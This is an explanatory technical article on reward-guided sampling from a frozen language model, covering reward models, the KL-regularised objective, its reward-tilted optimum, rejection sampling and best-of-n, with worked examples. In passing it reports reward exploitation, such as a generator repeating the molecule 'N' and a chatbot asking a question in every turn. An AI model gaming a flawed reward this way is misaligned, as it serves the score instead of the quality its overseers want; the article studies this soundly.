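# Reward-guided sampling from a language model with a frozen reference policy

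## The generator, the reward model and the sampler

Reward-guided sampling is a family of methods for drawing better text from a language model without changing the model. A second model, the reward model, scores each candidate text, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to decide which texts to keep or make more likely. Some methods choose among several complete answers, while others use the scores to guide the choice of each word. All of them try to raise the score while staying close to what the unmodified model would have produced, because the score is only an estimate of quality and tends to be unreliable for text unlike the reward model's training data.

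### The generator

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses OpenAI's GPT-2, whose vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens. The input text is the prompt, x. From the prompt and any tokens drawn so far, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities that add to one. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The program draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws the end-of-sequence token, and the finished output is the response, y.

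Users often divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 0.5, a gap of 1 between two tokens' logits becomes a gap of 2, which makes the more likely token 7.4 times as likely as the other. A low temperature therefore makes the output more predictable.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

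The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when drawn, including the end token. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. The product is exact even though the tokens are not assumed to be independent, because each probability is conditional on all the earlier tokens. Long responses have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰), so in practice people usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying.

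Computing the probability of one given response is therefore easy. But there are far too many possible responses to go through them all, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject. For example, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of just 24 tokens, and there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of that length.

### Why it is a policy, and what freezing means

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to language models by treating the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the completed response as the trajectory. Ziegler and colleagues instead treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. The product above makes the two readings agree. Methods that choose among complete responses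 use the response-level reading, while methods that steer generation token by token use the token-level one.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the probability distribution over responses given by the frozen generator, whose weights no longer change. The generator can be a raw pretrained model or one that has been trained further. For their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books and used the result as the reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a model that they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

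The reference policy also includes the sampling temperature. Ziegler and colleagues divided the logits by the temperature (0.7 in the style tasks) and used the sharpened model as their starting point. The same weights give different reference policies at temperatures 0.7 and 1, so a policy's distance from the reference depends on the reference's temperature.

### The reward model

Human labellers judge which responses are good by comparing them. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked for the best of four responses instead. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs and released 64,832 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

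The reward model trained on these pairs is usually a language model whose last layer, which produces logits, has been replaced with a linear layer that produces one number. In the common design, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes it, the new layer takes the model's internal state at the end token as input, so the score r(x, y) can depend on the whole response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million parameters to a 70-billion-parameter backbone, and the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a 72-billion-parameter chat model. *OR Else* (2026) uses less compute by keeping a one-billion-parameter model frozen and training only about a million parameters on top of it, with 8,000 pairs.

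The usual training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first response:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss −log P, averaged over the pairs. If the preferred response scores 3.0 and the rejected one 1.2, the gap of 1.8 gives a probability of 0.86 and a loss of 0.15. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.95. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

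The pull of each pair on the gap during training is 1 − P, which in the three cases is 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86. Pairs in the wrong order pull hardest. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* puts the largest pull at pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs that the model already orders correctly.)

A reward model's score of 3.0 has no meaning on its own. The difference between two responses' scores is the model's estimate of the log odds that a labeller would choose one response over the other. Adding 100 to every score leaves these differences, and therefore the predicted preferences, unchanged, so developers set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, while Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own outputs. Rescaling, unlike shifting, changes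 the differences between scores, and therefore how strongly a sampler that uses the size of the score steers its output.

### True reward and proxy

The true reward is the quality one wants, such as correctness or human approval. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the usual position that nobody can access the true reward function, so a model trained on preferences serves as a proxy. The proxy differs from the true reward at several stages.

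When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, and those labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time, so there may be little room for more agreement.

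Consistent labels can also reward the wrong thing. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers liked this. The researchers guess that some labellers used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

The reward model may also fit its labels imperfectly. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on altered summaries. It scored the original above a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. But when a human editor had improved a summary by making it shorter, it scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred that version 76.4% of the time. It scored a post's title above the same title printed twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for a smaller reward model.

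These models are old, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists a bias towards longer responses among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models. It adds that the formula doesn't allow for ties, that it assumes anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, and that it combines helpfulness, safety and accuracy into one number.

### Measuring distance from the reference policy

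Because the proxy is unreliable far from its training data, the sampler needs a measure of how far it has moved. The standard one is Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the definition:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

In words: draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of how much likelier it is under P than under Q, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a generator that answers yes or no with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a steered version with (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the steered version from the original is

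0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.51, so their order matters. Here P is always the steered distribution and Q is the reference policy. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it is infinite if P can produce an output that Q cannot.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats on 24-token continuations. At that KL, a continuation sampled from the tuned model is, on a geometric average, about 3,000 (e⁸) times more likely under that model than under the reference. This works out to a third of a nat per token, or roughly a 40% rise in the probability of each token drawn.

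Stiennon and colleagues penalise this divergence to keep the output varied and to keep the responses similar to those the reward model was fitted on. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on closeness to the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. The usual way to balance reward against divergence is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the penalty weight β is the reward deducted for each nat of divergence.

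### Two ways to use a reward model

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, sort the methods into "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on".

Generator improvement changes the generator's weights. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, while a KL penalty discourages divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. After training, the reward model is no longer needed, and each response takes no more compute than before. But the training itself takes a lot of compute (about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser of Stiennon and colleagues), and it fits the weights to one particular reward.

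An add-on changes how the system samples outputs but leaves the generator's weights alone. This adds computation to every request, but an operator can change the strength of the steering, or the reward itself, without changing the generator. The reward doesn't have to come from human preferences. In one set of experiments, Mudgal and colleagues used the logarithm of the response's length as the reward.

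### One prompt through the system

One post in the data of Stiennon and colleagues is by a twenty-year-old who is nervous about a first date at the beach and wants tips. The task is to summarise the post. The scores that follow are invented.

The sampler, ordinary code rather than a trained model, passes the post to the generator, which returns 50,257 logits. The sampler turns them into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the prefix (the unfinished response) and passes the post and prefix back to the generator. After perhaps thirty rounds, it draws the end token, which completes one summary. It then starts again with only the post, and repeats the process until it has four summaries.

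The sampler then sends each summary, together with the post, to the reward model, which gives the four summaries scores of 0.4, 1.9, −0.7 and 1.1. The sampler returns the highest-scoring summary to the user and discards the rest. This is the simplest method, best-of-n, with n = 4.

The gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so even if the reward model's probabilities are exactly right, about three labellers in ten would have picked the runner-up. The generator never receives a score, the reward model never receives the generator's probabilities, and no part of the system receives the true reward. Best-of-n needs only finished text, while a sampler that steers token by token needs the logits and a way to estimate from a prefix how well the finished response will score.

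### Where the methods came from

Researchers were steering fixed language models during sampling before reward models were used for chat. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tested weighted decoding, a 2017 technique that adds a bonus to each candidate word's log-probability according to features such as the word's rarity. A modest weight on rarity added a sensible follow-up question to the reply "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while a heavy weight produced a string of rare words from several languages. Later that year, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, replaced the word features with a small classifier for an attribute such as positive sentiment. They multiplied the language model's probability of a text by the classifier's probability that the text has the attribute, and approximated draws from that product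 by adjusting GPT-2's internal activations at each step, with a KL term to keep the text fluent. They also used the classifier to rank finished samples. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ranked samples with a learned reward model, taking the best of up to 2,048 summaries, chiefly to find out how far they could push the score before quality suffered. FUDGE (2021) scores prefixes to guide the choice of each token, and DExperts (2021) steers with specially fine-tuned language models. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) steers sentiment and toxicity with a small classifier, without retraining the generator, and uses DExperts as its baseline.

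## The target distribution of the KL-regularised objective

For a prompt x and a candidate policy π, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E averages over responses y drawn from π. Suppose a policy gains 2 points of reward over the reference at a distance of 3 nats. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 1.5 and the change is worth making. At β = 1 the penalty is 3, and the reference policy is better.

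Developers who train a policy average J over many prompts. The choice of distribution for one prompt does not restrict the choice for another, so the best policy overall is simply the best one for each prompt, and a sampler can work on one prompt at a time. (A trained network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may fall short of the best distribution on some of them.)

### Deriving the optimum

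Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution in closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses y

The target distribution of the KL-regularised objective is the reward-tilted distribution. It gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by the normalising constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

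To see why it is optimal, write out the objective in full, leaving out x to save space:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Take −β outside both sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator adds up to Z instead of one. By the definition of π*, the denominator equals Z π*(y). Substitute that, and split off the logarithm of Z:

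J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) ) + β log Z Σ π(y)

The probabilities π(y) add to one, which leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, and the maximum of J is β log Z. This holds whenever β is positive and Z is finite, and Z is finite for any reward that is bounded above.

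*From Approximation to Emergence* derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β + constant. This only finds a stationary point, so the argument also needs the strict concavity of J to show that the point is the unique maximum. The rewriting above shows this directly, and it also shows that a policy with a KL divergence of k nats from π* has a J exactly βk below the maximum.

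Dividing the target probabilities of two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

So β is the gap in reward that multiplies the odds between two responses by e. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so only gaps matter. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 in one paper can't be compared with a β of 0.1 in another unless the two reward models use the same scale.

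### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to Z = 2.38. Dividing by Z gives the target probabilities, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

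| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Target, β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

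At β = 1 the target's objective value is 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87, which equals log Z. The reference policy's value is 0.40. Always answering C earns the highest reward, but the KL penalty cancels almost all of it and leaves 0.004, so at this β the reference policy is better than always answering C.

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the target approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. The target's KL divergence from the reference policy then approaches its upper limit of log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 nats, because the target always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in twenty.

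If the reference policy gave C zero probability, C would stay at zero for every β and every finite reward, because multiplying zero by a finite factor gives zero. The softmax gives every token some probability, so zeros are rare unless the sampling settings remove unlikely tokens. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

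### Origins in KL-control

The objective comes from control theory, where KL-control means earning reward while deviating as little as possible from a given behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to generated sequences and traced it to work by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen, Rawlik and others in 2012. They maximised E[r]/c − KL, which is J/β with the constant c in place of β.

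Researchers trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy as the reference and trained another to follow rules of music theory. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated passage. The reward subtracted 100 points for each such note, and the share fell to 0.02% in the more successful of two KL-control versions. The researchers then trained a network on the rules alone, with no reference. The notes it came to choose typically had a probability of 0.026 under the frozen copy, about 1 in 38. The researchers describe this as essentially random, since the network had 38 actions to choose from.

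A second experiment, on text strings that encode molecules, went less well. A model could exploit the reward by producing the one-letter molecule "N" again and again, or long chains of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for both. With the corrected reward and the KL term, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Staying close to the reference did not offset the reward's bias towards simple molecules, and the researchers attribute the lower score partly to the reference itself, which made carbon very likely.

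Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the same objective for a chatbot. The reward combined signs that users were enjoying the conversation with a bonus for asking questions. Without the KL term, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always ran to the limit of 30 tokens, with phrases like "where did you say to me?". With the term, it wrote polite, cheerful and mostly plausible sentences. On a seven-point scale, human raters scored fluency at about 2.4 without the term and between 3.2 and 3.7 with it. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the original pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no better. The researchers suspect that their rewards left out part of what makes a conversation good.

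Ziegler and colleagues used the objective with a learned reward model later in 2019, and it became the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results from these tiny early networks are mainly of historical interest, but recent papers still disagree about how much variety the KL term preserves.

### Collapse and the Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider the objective without its penalty. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one always raises the average reward, so the optimum puts all probability on the best response, which in the example means always answering C. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from errors in the reward, because even a perfect reward and a perfect search would leave a generator with one output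 (or a few tied ones). They cite reports of less fluent and less varied text after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

Whether collapse is harmful depends on the task. A person who asks for one summary may want only the best one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, which is useful in high-stakes settings, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. The second reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the most likely output is not the same thing as the highest-reward output. For tasks that call for only the best output, the better reason for the penalty is that it also keeps responses close to those the reward model was fitted on.

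With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the reward-tilted distribution is the posterior. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues give an example where exp(r/β) is an actual probability. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random response from the reference policy is inoffensive.

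The rewards in the example are 0, 1 and 3, and a log-probability can't be above zero, so we subtract 3 from each reward, which leaves the target unchanged. The new rewards of −3, −2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.05, 0.14 and 1 that a response is acceptable. Multiplying these by the prior and renormalising gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 again. Any reward with an upper limit can be interpreted this way. Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihood, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

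In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the reward gap of 2 between C and B corresponds to estimated odds of 7.4 to 1 that a labeller would prefer C. The reference policy's odds for C over B are 1 to 5. When β = 1, the target odds are the product of the two, about 1.5 to 1 in favour of C.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term ruins the model, and that minimising a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, a 2021 fine-tuning method that gets comparable results by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π*‖π). This divergence is averaged over the target instead of the policy, so minimising it is not equivalent to maximising an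 expected reward.

This is a good argument against plain reward maximisation. It shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary, but not that it is unsuitable for the penalised objective, because the derivation above proves that maximising J and minimising the divergence from π* are the same problem. The divergence also can't be the only reason for good results, since the reward is part of the target.

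Korbak and colleagues note that J can be written as the expected value of a modified reward, r − β log(π/π_ref). Unlike an ordinary reward function, this one depends on the policy, so it is fair to object to calling the problem reinforcement learning. But the tools of reinforcement learning still apply, and *Sequence Tutor* had already derived learning algorithms from the penalised objective. Korbak takes a more moderate position in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). He shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, a broader family of methods that train a model towards a chosen distribution. He also borrows from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise in distribution matching's gradient estimates.

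The 2022 paper further claims that methods based on minimising a divergence naturally avoid collapse. That depends on β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, then so does the optimum, and infers that the generator can't collapse. But a probability can be above zero and still be negligible, like A's probability at β = 0.25 in the example. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on the best option's share of the target. If the best option has reference probability p and its reward exceeds every other by at least Δ, its share is at least

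p / ( p + (1 − p) exp(−Δ/β) )

A response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws gets more than 99% of the target distribution if its reward exceeds all the others by 18.5β. Because the target depends exponentially on reward, a modest reward gap can make up for a tiny reference probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The KL penalty guarantees that the optimum is not fully deterministic, but how much variety remains depends on the reward gaps and β.

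Networks trained on J can also lose variety because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, minimising KL(π‖π*) tends to be mode-seeking. A network that can't reproduce the whole target may settle on one cluster of good responses and drop the others. The opposite direction, KL(π*‖π), heavily penalises a network for missing any part of the target. Both directions have the same optimum when the policy can match the target exactly, so this loss of variety comes from the approximation, not the target.

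Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several limitations besides reward model errors. The labellers in most studies came from the United States or Southeast Asia and may not represent anyone else. The Bayesian view also helps little in choosing settings such as β, and it does not explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

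The formula for the target explains part of that last pattern. Suppose the scores of reference responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL), which is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. This holds for the targets at different values of β, but a policy partway through training at a fixed β need not follow it.

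The dispute over names matters less for a frozen generator, since there is no policy to train. The goal can still be defined in the same way, without reference to training.

### A wrong target and a poor sample

Korbak and colleagues divide the work into modelling (choosing the target distribution) and inference (sampling from it or approximating it). The target doesn't have to come from a learned score. For example, if a chatbot must never curse, one can set the probability of every response containing a curse word to zero and rescale the rest, preserving their relative probabilities.

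Either target can be used with more than one method. Reinforcement learning corresponds to variational inference, which searches for the network weights that bring the model's distribution closest to the posterior. Methods that do not change the generator correspond to sampling-based inference. The simplest of these discards unacceptable responses and draws again. The paper also places weighted decoding and the Plug and Play method in this group.

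Separating the target distribution from the sampler distinguishes two failures that can look alike in the output. Suppose that response C, which has a 5% probability under the reference policy, has a true reward of −2 but the reward model scores it 3 by mistake. An exact sampler at β = 1 returns C 42% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.15 under the reference policy to −0.56. The error is entirely in the target. Now suppose that the score of 3 is correct, so the target is right, but the sampler draws only four responses from the reference policy and picks one. C is among them with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, so the sampler can't return C 42% of the time, as the target requires.

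More computation fixes a poor sample but increases the damage from a wrong target. With the mistaken score, the four-draw sampler would do less damage than the exact one because it would rarely draw C. A weak sampler can therefore hide a fault in the reward model until someone improves the sampler. Testing on the reward model's own score won't reveal the fault, since more computation raises that score whether the problem is a poor sample or a wrong target.

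### Why Z is out of reach for text

Z is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. For text, the sum has a term for every possible response, and each term needs a probability from the generator and a score from the reward model. The 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues already give about 10¹¹³ terms, and modern responses are often far longer. The generator and the reward model are neural networks, and there is no known shortcut for computing the sum.

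Z is also the mean of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can be estimated from samples, though Rafailov and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation. Rare responses with high scores can dominate the average. In the example at β = 0.5, Z is 22.7, and C contributes 20.2 of that although it appears in only one draw out of twenty. A sample of twenty responses has a 36% chance of missing C, in which case the estimate is around 2.7. Reducing the standard error to 10% of Z takes about 1,500 draws, even though the prompt has only three possible answers. The smaller β is, the more the estimate depends on responses that the sample may not contain.

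*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes FlowRL, which instead learns an estimate of the normalising constant Z along with the policy. But knowing Z would not be enough to sample from the target. It would give the exact target probability of any given response, but would not help find the responses with high target probability. Sampling one token at a time has the same difficulty, because each prefix has its own sum over all possible completions.

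Comparing two given responses is still easy, because Z cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to train a policy directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. A sampler with a frozen generator can also use it to compute exactly how much more often the target would produce one complete response than another.

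## Drawing complete responses and choosing among them

The simplest samplers draw complete responses from the frozen generator, score each one and select which to return. Rejection sampling draws exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, but the number of responses it needs isn't known in advance. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n fix the number of responses but only approximate that distribution.

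### Rejection sampling

Apart from the constant Z, the target gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β). Draws from the generator already come in the reference proportions, so the sampler only has to keep each draw with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). A probability can't exceed one, so divide by the largest value that exp(r/β) can take. The probability of accepting a response y is then

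exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest score of any response. The sampler draws a response, scores it, and picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the acceptance probability, it returns the response. Otherwise it discards the response and draws a new one.

In any round, the chance of drawing y and accepting it is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / exp(r_max/β). The denominator is the same for every response, so the accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly, and the sampler doesn't need to compute Z.

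Responses A, B and C from the previous section have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scores of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the sampler accepts them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.14 and 1. In 1,000 draws, it accepts about 35 of 700 As, 34 of 250 Bs and all 50 Cs. These 119 responses are in the target proportions of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The sampler therefore needs about 8.4 draws on average for each response it returns. At β = 0.5, it needs 17.8. As β approaches zero, the average approaches 20 because the sampler accepts almost nothing but C.

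The average number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which equals the ratio π*/π_ref for the top-scoring response, where that ratio is largest. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio under the target distribution, so it can't exceed the logarithm of this maximum. Exact sampling by this method therefore requires at least e^KL draws on average. At the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, that is at least about 3,000 draws for one 24-token continuation, and possibly far more.

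The sampler also needs r_max, the highest score the reward model can give, which nobody knows for a neural reward model. If the guess is too high, the output distribution is still correct, but sampling takes more draws. With a ceiling of 5 instead of 3, the example at β = 1 takes 62 draws instead of 8.4. A guess that is too low changes the output distribution. With a ceiling of 1, the sampler accepts every B and every C, and returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.46, 0.45 and 0.09. This is the target distribution for scores capped at 1 rather than for the reward model's actual scores.

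A cruder rule accepts the first response that scores at least some threshold, so it doesn't need r_max. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this rewind-and-repeat. If a reference response passes with probability w, the rule takes 1/w draws on average and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/w). With a threshold of 1 in the example, w is 0.30. The sampler then needs only 3.3 draws on average and never returns A. Its average reward is 1.33 and its KL divergence is 1.20 nats, whereas the target at β = 1 has a higher average reward, 1.55, at only 0.68 nats. Much of the threshold rule's KL divergence comes from excluding A completely, and the rule leaves the odds of C to B the same as in the reference.

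### Best-of-n

The output probabilities of best-of-n have a simple formula when no two responses tie. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The winner is y in the first case but not the second, so, as Beirami and colleagues show,

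π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

For n = 4 in the example, A wins only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.24. C wins if it is drawn at least once, which has probability 0.19, as found earlier. B wins with the remaining probability of 0.57.

No value of n reproduces the target at β = 1. With n = 11, C's share is 0.43, close to the target's 0.42, but A falls to 0.02 and B rises to 0.55. The target gives A and B 0.29 each. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would behave the same whether C scored 1.01 or 300, whereas the target depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

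### How far best-of-n moves from the reference

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 2.93 at n = 50. The formula comes from each response's quantile u, the share of reference responses that score below it. If there are no ties and every response has a tiny probability, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single reference draw. The highest of n such draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of a response at quantile u by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, which is log n + (n − 1) E[log u]. For the highest of n uniform draws, log u averages −1/n, and the formula follows.

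Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. A response with a sizeable probability covers a whole interval of quantiles, as C does from 0.95 to 1 in the example. Taking the highest of n draws makes the upper end of that interval more likely. The formula counts this shift as divergence, but every point in the interval gives C, so the formula overstates the divergence. The example's actual divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4 and 2.60 at n = 50.

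The formula's error can grow without limit as n increases. Suppose a generator answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model prefers 1. The divergence of best-of-n from the reference can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the value for always answering 1, but the formula keeps rising with n. In general, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. It is therefore accurate for long, open-ended answers, where even the most likely response is very rare, but poor for short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far from the true divergence at n ≈ 20.

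They propose an estimate that also uses the reference probability of the returned response, and it closely followed the true divergence in their experiments. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true value. Published plots that use the formula overstate how far best-of-n is from the reference, and so understate its reward at a given KL divergence.

### In what sense best-of-n is nearly optimal

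At the same 0.46 nats as best-of-4, the reward-tilted distribution (β ≈ 1.16) would return A, B and C with probabilities 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34. Its average reward would be 1.32, compared with 1.13 for best-of-4, so best-of-4 is clearly suboptimal here under the KL-regularised objective.

Best-of-n does better when the scores vary smoothly. If the reference scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, best-of-4 gains 1.03σ on average, while the target at the same KL gains 1.13σ by the square-root formula in the previous section. Best-of-50 gains 2.25σ, compared with 2.42σ for the target. In both cases, best-of-n gets more than 90% of the gain available at the same KL.

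Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, get a stronger result by changing the measure of success to the win rate, the probability that a response from the sampler scores higher than one from the reference policy. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence multiplies the reference probability by exp(cQ), where Q is the response's quantile and the constant c sets the strength. This is the usual tilted form with the quantile in place of the score. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), because its n samples and the one reference response are all equally likely to score highest. This is within one percentage point of the optimum for every n, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

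The proof assumes continuous scores and a different score for every response, but the result still holds almost exactly in the three-response example. If ties count as half a win, best-of-4 beats the reference 73.9% of the time, the same rate as the best possible policy at 0.46 nats.

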